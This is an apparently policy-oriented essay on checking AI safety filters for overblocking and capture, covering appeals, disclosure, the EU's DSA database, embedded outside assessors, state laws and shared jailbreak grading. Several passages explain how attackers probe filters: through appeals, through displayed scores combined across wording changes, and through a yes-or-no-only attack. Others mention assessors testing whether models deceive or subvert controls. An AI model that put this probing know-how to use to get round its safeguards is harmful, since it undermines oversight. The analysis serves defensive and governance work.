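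Group complaints help people who wouldn't appeal alone. Three civil society organizations sent Appeals Centre Europe disputes about hate speech that platforms had left up. The centre could see the posts in more than 1,000 cases, and it overturned the platform's decision in 68% of them. The rate was 84% for one of the three, the Slovak association digiQ. Group complaints can also reveal a pattern that a single dispute would not, such as weak moderation in Slovak. But the centre knew of only a handful of cases in which platforms had carried out these rulings. Group complaints also favor whoever is best organized. An immigrant advice center could use them to challenge Larkfield's filter, but so could the tax preparation firms, so Larkfield should ask who funds a group and check its complaints against the random sample.

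Batch correction reverses every decision that had the same cause. On June 5, 2026, OpenAI discovered that a fault had wrongly suspended some users, and it restored their accounts without waiting for each user to appeal. The incident lasted less than three hours, according to Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026).

The broader fix may have missed some people. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user banned that day reported an automated rejection of their appeal, and support staff suggested appealing again. In another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, staff acknowledged that a user's appeal might have been processed before the fix. Neither thread shows whether these bans were mistakes, but an operator that corrects a batch of bans should also reopen the appeals it has already rejected. This may also lift some deserved suspensions.

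### Whether appeals help attackers

Appeals add little to what an attacker can already learn about the filter by sending thousands of variations of a request and seeing which ones it blocks. An attacker could also learn something by contesting many slightly different requests and noting which appeals succeed.

If Larkfield allowed five appeals per account each month, someone with 100 accounts would get at most 500 more yes-or-no decisions a month, and they would arrive slowly. A careless reviewer is a greater danger, because an attacker could invent a convincing excuse and obtain the blocked answer. For the most dangerous subjects, an operator can correct the rule after a successful appeal without releasing the answer to that user, and give only a broad reason for its decision.

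Punishing people who lose appeals is riskier. The DSA lets platforms suspend users who repeatedly file unfounded complaints, and Maynard counted 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, about 1.5 million of them at YouTube. OpenAI also warns that it may act against misuse of its complaints process. Some of these users surely filed baseless complaints, but the threat of suspension may also deter honest people who are unsure of the rules or write poorly in the required language. A monthly limit on appeals would slow attackers without punishing anyone for a single failed appeal. Random review avoids the problem because the operator chooses the cases, so an attacker can't use them to test the filter.

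## Making the filter visible and checking it from outside

Appeals and random reviews mostly inform the operator. Outsiders can look for capture or unequal treatment only if the operator tells them something about the filter or lets them inspect it.

### Four kinds of disclosure

| Disclosure | Abuse it can expose | Abuse it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a block to the user, with a reason | Secretly weakened answers, or a rule stretched to cover a harmless request | Unequal treatment, because each user sees only one case |
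| Published rules and thresholds, with a log of changes | A rule that serves a private interest, or one that keeps growing | Unequal enforcement of a fair rule |
| Error rates by category and group | Unequal enforcement | The motive behind a rule |
| A log of government requests | Official pressure | Unrecorded hints, and pressure from companies |

Larkfield's ban on "individual advice on deductions", which employees of tax preparation firms drafted, shows why an operator needs more than one of these measures. A taxpayer would learn from a notice that the ban had blocked a question about a home office, but would need a change log naming the drafters and their employers to learn who wanted the ban. Statistics would show the jump in daily blocks, and an empty log of government requests would make official pressure a less likely cause.

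Published thresholds are of limited use to outsiders because a score of 0.8 may mean different things from different classifiers, and retraining can change its meaning again. Outsiders learn more from the error rates that a threshold produces. But an operator should still disclose any threshold that differs between users. Meta, for example, used a different threshold for comments from the Palestinian territories.

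Larkfield should also report error rates by language, because a low overall rate can hide a large gap between languages. It already knows the language of each question. It shouldn't collect users' race or religion to report error rates by group, because auditors can test for those gaps with paired prompts.

### Whether visibility helps attackers

The main objection to disclosure is that users can probe a safeguard they can see, so the operator may have to block more borderline requests to make it robust. Anthropic made this argument when it defended Fable 5's hidden limit on AI development.

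How much an attacker gains by probing a filter depends on what the filter shows. Suppose a classifier scores an attacker's request at 0.90 and blocks anything at 0.70 or above. The attacker has thought of 20 changes to the wording. Seven would each lower the score by 0.03, and the other 13 would each raise it by 0.03. If the filter displays its scores, the attacker can try each change once, combine the seven that help, and get through at 0.69. If it shows only whether it blocked the request, no single change alters the visible result, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations works.

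Real attackers don't guess at random, and the UK AI Security Institute has published an attack that needs only the filter's yes-or-no decisions. Operators should therefore keep scores private but not expect this to stop a skilled attacker. Hiding the block from users as well would remove another signal, but someone who asked for attack code could still run what they received and see whether it worked.

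Publishing the rules gives away much less. A criminal already expects an AI company to block ransomware. Anthropic has published long lists of what Fable 5's cybersecurity filter should block, such as tampering with logs or hijacking internet routes, and what it should allow, such as taking malware apart to study it. The company also invited security researchers to submit ways around the filter. It gave no thresholds or error rates, but it evidently didn't think the rules had to be secret.

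A visible filter may still need a wider safety margin, as Anthropic argued, though the company never published how many extra false positives its own change caused. Suppose a hidden filter makes 1,000 mistakes a day and a visible one starts at 2,000. If users' complaints help staff halve the visible filter's mistakes every month, its total after four months will be lower (112,500 compared with 120,000). If staff ignore the complaints, its total will stay higher. Even while the visible filter makes more mistakes, the people it blocks know to look for an answer elsewhere.

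### What to publish and what to show in confidence

An operator can safely publish its filter's categories, error rates and change log. It has better reasons to withhold the classifier, because an attacker with a copy could test millions of requests without anyone noticing. Real users' questions should also stay private, and so should auditors' test prompts, because an operator that saw the prompts could train the filter to pass the test.

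Inspectors can examine this material in confidence, but they need to know that the classifier they are shown is the one in use. The operator could publish a cryptographic hash of each version, which is a short code computed from a file that changes whenever the file does. An inspector could then compute the hash of the copy under inspection and compare it with the published one. A match wouldn't prove that the operator's servers run that copy, so the inspector should also send some prompts through an ordinary account and check that the decisions match the copy's.

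### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The European Union has tried disclosure on a large scale. Under its Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts a user's post must tell the user what it did, which facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and which law or term of service the post broke. *Automated Transparency* (2024), a legal and empirical study, explains that platforms must also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database. The largest platforms also publish separate transparency reports, which must include the error rates of their automated moderation, according to *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023).

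*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analyzed all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. A significant fraction of the data was inconsistent, either internally or with the platforms' own reports, and X had the most inconsistencies. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that X, Facebook and Instagram reported no fully automated decisions to the database, although all three described automated moderation in their transparency reports, and Facebook and Instagram described a lot of it.

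Researchers could catch this discrepancy only because the law made platforms report similar facts in two places, and they still couldn't tell which account was right. The 2025 study also found that platforms can formally comply while giving minimal or vague details. Because the entries contain no personal data, researchers can't use them alone to compare how platforms treat different groups of users.

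The database covers restrictions on what people post, so a chatbot's refusal wouldn't appear in it. An AI operator doing something similar could disclose fewer decisions and have outsiders check them. If independent experts judged 2,000 randomly chosen blocks each month, they could estimate the share that were wrong to within about two percentage points, which wouldn't be possible from millions of entries filled in by the operator itself.

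### Asking governments what they requested

To learn about official pressure on AI companies, the Oversight Board sent freedom of information requests in 2026 to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. It asked whether the agencies had contacted AI companies to obtain users' prompts or the models' answers, or to make models produce or avoid particular information or opinions. Board member Asare-Kyei (2026) writes in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* that the requests "were all declined".

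Twelve agencies replied that they had no such information or no relevant policy. Britain's science and technology department said answering would cost too much, and it stopped replying after the Board narrowed the request. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding most of the information, India's Election Commission cited trade secrets, and the South African agency sent no formal response.

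The twelve may never have contacted an AI company, or an official may have made a phone call that left no record. The Board also didn't send requests to China or the United States, whose governments have openly influenced AI models. So the exercise reveals little about how much pressure governments apply, but it shows that outsiders can't rely on them to report it.

Asare-Kyei notes that Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government requests for user data they receive and how many they comply with. Those numbers don't cover requests to change a model's answers. OpenAI also publishes its policy on requests to restrict content, under which it may tell the affected user.

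A useful log would record which agency made each request, the date, what the agency asked for, the legal basis and what the operator did. It should include informal contacts, such as the tax commissioner's friendly email to Larkfield. Where the law forbids immediate publication, the operator could show the entry to an inspector and publish it later. Larkfield should log requests from companies in the same way, since the preparation firms had more influence over its filter than any official.

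### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026, two AI companies began letting outside evaluators work on their premises, starting with Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had "employee-like" access. The team's six members use company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

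A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies whether models work against their developers, set out its plans in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a research nonprofit, described its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares three of the arrangements.

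| Assessor | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models subvert controls and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |

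METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

A company's right to redact a review can matter more than its right to veto it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR under older terms that let Anthropic block publication altogether, but the company removed nothing. That review relied on a single internal report. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw much more, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. METR could still tell readers which conclusions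 depended on the redacted evidence.

Even so, METR's access exposed a detail missing from Anthropic's public report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had publicly said AI sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In a private version of the report, the company's best estimate was only just below two, and it admitted that the true figure might be higher. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. An inspector could examine a filter's published figures in the same way. For example, an inspector with Anthropic's logs could find out how often biologists were switched to the weaker model, since the published figure of "less than 5%" of sessions covers all users.

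A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, saying the missing details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding them made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that the committee would keep the report confidential, so commercial sensitivity was no reason to withhold it, and asked for a copy by December 11. Byrne is right that sharing a report in confidence differs from publishing it, though every additional reader makes a leak more likely. If an operator alone decides who may inspect its secrets, it can choose the inspectors least likely to cause it trouble.

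OpenAI's critics complained about access as well as redactions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that nobody could read the company's internal messages and that only two assessors seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

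By early December, Apollo itself was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", in the words of its head of research, Alex Meinke (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. Apollo could raise the dispute in public because its agreement lets it explain the limits on its work. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Any operator that invites inspectors should accept these terms, because they make it harder to pass off a restricted inspection as a thorough one.

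None of the published plans covers overblocking or unequal treatment. OpenAI's program focuses on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes earlier outside tests of GPT-5, which dealt with dangers such as deception, laboratory work and cyberattacks. Assessors who check only for missed dangers could make overblocking worse, since the simplest way to satisfy them is to lower the filter's threshold for blocking.

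Overblocking should be easier to check than most of the risks these assessors study. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and argues that evaluators' private judgments are therefore a poor basis for safety standards. To measure a filter's false positive rate, experts can label a sample of requests, count the ones wrongly blocked and publish the result, though they may disagree about some requests. METR's team at Anthropic could do this if someone added it to their task.

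### What the state laws require

Three American states have passed laws on advanced AI, all focused on severe harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but a filter that wrongly blocks a million medical questions wouldn't normally count as one.

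Two other provisions come closer. A developer that releases a new model must publish any general restrictions on its use, though the law doesn't require it to publish error rates. The developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. This second provision might apply if an operator claimed that a filter prevented catastrophes but its records showed that it had built the filter to hinder competitors. But the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a plausible safety reason would probably be a defense.

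From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the audit requirement as the first in any state. These audits could become a model for checking filters, but an auditor of a catastrophic-risk framework has no obvious reason to test whether a filter blocks Hindi speakers more often than English speakers.

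California's rule on redactions would work well for filters. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator who later gains access to the full version can check whether the reasons were honest.

### Giving public-interest groups a seat

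In *Tripartism* (1991), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a remedy for capture that relies on outsiders with rights of their own. They argued that a regulator and a company that deal with each other for years can learn to solve problems cheaply through trust, but the same trust makes capture easier. Rotating the regulator's staff or restricting their discretion would reduce capture but also destroy much of the useful cooperation.

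Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep the cooperation and add a third party. Under their plan, a public-interest group would see all the information the regulator has, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same power as the regulator to sue or prosecute. The regulator could still forgive a minor violation, but it couldn't do so secretly in return for a favor.

Larkfield could give a taxpayers' group the same error rates and draft rules that its managers see, and a seat at the meetings where the managers decide on changes. The right to sue is harder to copy, because no regulatory statute governs Larkfield's filter. The group would still need some similar power to do more than watch, so Larkfield could promise by contract to let the group send any rule to an outside panel and to follow the panel's decision.

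The group might itself be captured. The preparation firms could fund it, or offer its director a job. Friendships with people at the firms could also compromise its independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Those ties haven't made METR uncritical. Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". But that criticism doesn't resolve Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes.

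Ayres and Braithwaite proposed that groups compete, so that if one were captured, a rival could expose it and take its place. Suppose the wider tax filter is worth $5 million a year to the preparation firms, and buying a group's silence costs $1 million. If only one group is watching, the firms gain $4 million. If six independent groups are watching and any of them could expose the scheme, buying their silence would cost $6 million, more than the filter is worth. But if all six depend on one donor, the firms need to persuade only that donor.

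Competition can also reward groups for sounding alarmed. A group that raises money by denouncing filters may call every mistaken block censorship, while one that campaigns against fraud may object to every exemption. Larkfield could seat one group of each kind and require both to base their arguments on the same random sample of blocks.

### Dividing control of the filter

An operator can also make capture harder by having one body write the rules, a second train the classifier and set its threshold, and a third review the results. The preparation firms' employees could still have drafted Larkfield's ban on deduction advice, but reviewers with no stake in defending the wording would have found that it mostly blocked ordinary questions.

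Dividing control also makes it easier for each body to blame another. The rule writers can say the classifier goes too far, and the engineers can say the rule is vague. Reviewers should therefore record the cause of each mistake. If 70 of 100 wrong blocks followed the rule as written and the classifier misapplied it in the other 30, the writers have 70 to fix and the engineers have 30. The reviewers also need the power to suspend a rule, and a budget that neither of the other bodies controls.

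Each body's mandate should be narrow. If Larkfield's rule writers may prohibit only answers that would help someone deceive a tax authority, they can't prohibit deduction advice without asking the board to widen their mandate, which would put the change in the log. A broad mandate to "prevent harm" would let them prohibit it without asking anyone.

Rules should expire as well. Larkfield could let each one lapse after a year unless the writers renew it and publish its error rates. Emergencies need faster action, so the engineers could add a rule on their own, but it would end after 30 days. Without a fixed end date, an emergency rule could stay in force too long, as Meta's lowered removal thresholds did.

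Someone who wants a looser filter could also exploit an expiry date by stalling the renewal until a necessary rule lapses. For the most dangerous subjects, such as nerve agents, the rule should stay in force until the writers decide whether to renew it, and the operator should announce publicly that the decision is late.

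## Using several providers and filters

Dividing control inside Larkfield doesn't help a taxpayer if all three bodies agree on a bad rule, but a second tax assistant with a different filter might. Competition also reduces what anyone gains by capturing one provider, because blocked users can go elsewhere. But people with harmful requests can go elsewhere too, and competing providers may end up with much the same filter.

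### Four ways to give users a choice

| Source of choice | What it asks of the user | Who still has power over the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Competing closed models | Opening another account, perhaps paying for it, and moving files | Each provider, over its own model |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download | Suitable hardware, or a company that hosts the model | The developer that trained the model, and any host |
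| Filters that users choose (middleware) | Comparing filters and trusting one with private questions | The provider, which decides what reaches the chosen filter |
| Classifiers that apply a deployer's written policy | Usually nothing, because the company that runs the app chooses | The deployer, and the developer that trained the classifier |

Francis Fukuyama and colleagues proposed middleware for social media in Stanford University's *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale* (2020) because they worried about the power of a few platforms over political debate. They wanted independent companies to offer software that would sit between a platform and its users and rank, label or hide posts as each user preferred. The social network Bluesky works partly this way. Its users can subscribe to independent labeling services and decide whether to hide posts with a given label.

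Middleware suits chatbots less well than social media, because an added filter can remove an answer but can't restore one that the provider has already blocked. It would give users more freedom only if the provider cut its own filter to a minimum and left the rest to filters that users choose. The companies behind those filters would also read users' questions, which is a bigger problem for tax or medical advice than for public posts.

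In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight classifiers that take a written policy as input along with the text to be judged. Deployers, the companies that build apps on AI models, can therefore change the policy without retraining the classifier. Most classifiers need retraining because they learn a fixed policy from labeled examples. Larkfield could replace "individual advice on deductions" with "help deceiving a tax authority" and test the change the same day. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples can be more accurate, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and costly to run on all traffic. Users gain a choice only if the deployer offers them one. Thousands of deployers with different policies could also share one classifier's weaknesses, such as poor accuracy in Somali.

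Open-weight models take the most control away from the operator. When a model runs on a user's own computer, its developer can't change a filter's threshold or ban the user's account, and a skilled user can retrain the model to remove most of its refusals. Users give up some quality, because the best open-weight models, which come from Chinese companies, trail the best closed ones by some months.

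Most honest users could manage with an open-weight model a few months behind the best closed ones. But the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so someone who wants to escape an American company's caution about political satire may run into restrictions that China requires developers to train in. The short gap also limits how much a closed model's filter can do to prevent misuse. If open-weight models matched a closed model's hacking skills six months later, the filter would delay wide access to those skills by at most six months.

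### The arithmetic of wrong blocks and misses

Suppose three providers each wrongly block 5% of legitimate requests. If their errors are independent, so that a block by one makes a block by another no more likely, all three will block only 0.0125% of those requests (0.05³), or one in 8,000. If the three filters are identical, they will all block the same 5%, and trying another provider will not help.

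Suppose each provider independently misses 1% of harmful requests. Someone who tries all three fails only if all three catch the request, so the chance of success is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If the filters are identical, the chance stays at 1%.

In general, let *f*₁ to *f*ₖ be the false positive rates of *k* providers and *m*₁ to *m*ₖ their miss rates. If errors are independent, the share of legitimate requests blocked everywhere is

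*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ,

and the share of harmful requests that get through somewhere is

1 − (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂) … (1 − *m*ₖ).

Every added provider lowers the first figure and raises the second. One careless provider can also make the others' filters largely ineffective. If two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests and a third misses 30%, someone who tries all three succeeds about 31% of the time.

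Given 10 million legitimate requests and 1,000 harmful ones, a single provider would block 500,000 of the legitimate requests and let through 10 of the harmful ones. Three independent providers would leave only 1,250 legitimate requests unanswered but let through about 30 harmful ones, a gain of roughly 25,000 legitimate answers for each additional harmful one.

For rude limericks, the benefits of using several providers far outweigh the risks. People also disagree about which satire is harmful, so one provider may think it right to allow satire that another would block, and users can pick the provider whose judgment they prefer. But hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should explain how to make a nerve agent. A single answer could contribute to many deaths, and whoever gets it from one provider can pass it on to people the other providers blocked.

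### The cost of switching

The calculation above assumes that everyone who is blocked tries all three providers. A determined attacker probably will, but many honest users will give up. If only one in ten blocked honest users tries the other two providers, the share of legitimate requests that go unanswered falls from 5% to about 4.5%, while the attacker's chance of success still triples. Easier switching would therefore mostly help honest users.

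Asking a second chatbot one question takes a minute, but switching to it permanently is harder for someone whose assistant has months of saved conversations and files. A business may also have tested its prompts on one model and negotiated contracts on privacy and security, so it may accept a few wrong blocks rather than switch. For security professionals, approval under Anthropic's trusted access program doesn't carry over to OpenAI's. Users who don't know that a filter weakened an answer have no reason to try another provider.

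Routing services can make it easier to use several providers by automatically sending a blocked request to another one. If each provider reported the category of every block, a router could resend tax questions and satire but not requests about weapons. But if most people reached AI through one router, whoever ran it would become the new central operator.

Providers could also let users export their history in a form that rivals can read, and could accept each other's vetting. Sharing only approvals would let a security tester apply just once, whereas sharing rejections as well would mean that one mistaken decision excluded an honest applicant everywhere.

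### Whether different filters make the same mistakes

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared tool can do harm even when it is more accurate than the tools it replaces. In a simple version of their model, two employers each hire one person. Each can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks more accurately than either employer. If both use the algorithm, the employer who chooses second has to take the next name on the same list, which contains the same mistakes. Its own ranking would have added an independent judgment. Under some conditions, it is rational for both employers to use the algorithm, even though their combined hires are worse than if each had ranked the applicants itself.

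The overall loss from monoculture may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on it for one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture in that market doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But overall welfare can be high even when every employer rejects the same applicants. Filtering also differs from hiring, since two providers can answer the same question but an applicant usually takes only one job. For filters, whether every provider blocks the same people matters more than the overall loss.

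Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured this by comparing how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen if failures were independent. For filters, the measure is

*H* = (share of legitimate requests that every filter blocks) / (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ).

An *H* of 1 means that shared failures are as common as they would be if the filters' errors were independent. Suppose a tester sends 100,000 legitimate requests to three filters that each block 5%, and all three block the same 500. Independent errors would produce an average of 12.5 shared blocks, so *H* is 40. Identical filters would all block the same 5,000, giving an *H* of 400.

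The highest possible value of *H* depends on the filters' error rates. For three identical filters that each block 1%, *H* is 10,000, though they shut out far fewer people than filters that each block 5%, so the tester should publish the share blocked everywhere along with *H*. A high value also doesn't prove that providers copied each other, because any filter is prone to block some harmless questions, such as one about the lethal dose of a medicine.

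Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing training data or an underlying model makes systems fail the same people. Systems that shared training data did so more often on all three of the study's fairness datasets. Two companies that buy the same labeled examples may therefore block the same harmless questions, even if each trains its own classifier. The effect of sharing data was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an auditor who only compared groups could miss much of it. Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects. Adding a thin layer to an unchanged model led to more shared failures than retraining the model for each task.

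Later studies found shared errors in commercial products. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined systems for text, images and speech. It found that every available system failed some of the same users, and that improvements to individual systems rarely helped them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one benchmark, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

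Those studies measured wrong answers, and refusals may follow a different pattern. In the rare-disease test by Okonkwo and colleagues, Fable 5 refused nearly every request for a diagnosis, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.8 refused none. Fable 5's biology filter was unusual at the time, so a doctor who switched to either of the other models could get an answer for every case. It is less certain that switching would help with requests for political criticism. The Oversight Board sent the same requests to ten models, which is the right design for measuring shared refusals, but the averages it reported don't show how many requests all ten refused.

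### A shared scale for jailbreaks

Providers' filters can become more alike even if each company trains its own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve AI developers' published policies for managing severe risks, a type of policy METR introduced in 2023. The jailbreak scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google would go further by giving companies a common measure of how urgently to respond to a jailbreak. The draft covers only cybersecurity and scores each technique on four dimensions.

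| Dimension | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can already do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth: how many kinds of attack it works for | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets and methods |
| Ease of weaponization: how much work it takes to turn it into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
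| Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn it | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the calculation stops at level 0. Assessors can raise the final level for reasons outside the table, for example if a technique has no quick fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

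Capability gain depends on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could have found the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be at level 0. The grades of many techniques should likewise fall as open-weight models catch up, which would give companies less reason to keep a strict filter.

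Someone still has to judge what other tools can do. After the bypass that led to the June export directive, Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration, which would mean the capability gain was close to zero. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, says the bypass apparently yielded information useful for cyberattacks. A common scale would help the two sides see where they disagree but wouldn't settle the disagreement.

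A mistaken grade could also remove the benefit of having several providers. If three filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless debugging questions and their errors are independent, all three will block only one such question in a million. But if a high grade leads all three companies to target the same warning sign, their filters may all block the same one question in 100, even though none has a higher false positive rate than before.

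### Shared hashes and content cartels

Social media companies have more experience with shared filtering. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a common database of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of terrorist images and videos. When one company adds a hash, the others can search their own services for copies of the file. Each company decides whether to remove a match, but a small platform with few reviewers may delete every match.

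The companies originally limited the database to material connected with groups on a United Nations sanctions list. Most terrorist groups on that list are Islamist, so the database covered violent Islamist propaganda much better than violent far-right propaganda, and every participating platform had the same gap. The companies broadened the database after a far-right gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019.

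In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2020) called such arrangements "content cartels", meaning platforms that cooperate to remove material or users without adequate oversight. Douek accepted that cooperation has benefits, since small platforms lack the resources to find every terrorist video themselves. But it also extends the largest companies' influence over what people can say elsewhere, and makes it harder to hold any one company responsible. Outsiders can't inspect the database to check whether it includes, for example, videos that activists posted as evidence of war crimes.

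Anthropic's scale is more open in some ways. The company published the criteria, asked for criticism, and plans to grade techniques for getting around a filter instead of users' own words. But the effects of a mistake are harder to trace. A wrongly added hash affects copies of one file, which a reviewer could find and restore. If a grade is too high, companies adjust their classifiers in response, and nobody has a list of the harmless requests those classifiers will then block.

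The most serious grades will be the hardest to check, because publishing a dangerous technique would help attackers. The partners could let outside experts regrade a random sample in confidence and publish how often they disagreed with the original grades. The partners could also record which companies chose a milder response than the grade suggested, and what happened afterwards. If those companies suffered no more misuse than the others, the grade was probably too high.

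### Antitrust limits on joint safety work

The companies that write shared safety standards are also competitors. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they condemn some agreements to limit production without considering the reasons. Safety may not be a defense even when courts do weigh the effects. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding on projects would endanger the public.

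Felstead thought the legal risk of a joint pause in AI development would grow with the level of commitment, from little if each company decides on its own to pause to a lot if companies formally promise each other to do so. Joint work on filters probably follows the same pattern. A company that warns a rival about a new jailbreak limits nobody's product, but three companies that promised each other to block the same questions would be limiting what all three sell.

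The issue reached court in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down together. He asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, and Sam Altman answered that OpenAI needn't wait for one. On September 18, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports the subscribers' argument that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

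Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The complaint treats the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. If that argument succeeds, companies will have a reason not to ask publicly whether a joint safety measure is legal, and outsiders will learn less about such measures.

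Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks had already proposed an exemption in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Their bill would let companies share information about certain severe risks and agree to delay or limit the release or use of AI because of those risks. The risks include biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that escapes human control. Offensive or political speech isn't on the list, so a joint filter for satire would get no protection. This limit is sensible because it lets companies coordinate where a single miss could be disastrous and keeps them competing where people disagree about what is harmful.

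Other parts of the bill would make capture easier. The bill says its exemption for sharing information doesn't permit boycotts or dividing up a market, but it doesn't say the same about agreements to limit AI. Its list of risks also includes AI that dangerously speeds up its own improvement, which leading companies might cite to defend a joint refusal to help rivals build models. They would have to prove that safety was essentially their only purpose, which would be difficult when the refusal also protected their sales. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department of such an agreement in advance, but the bill would keep those notices secret, so the public might never hear of it.

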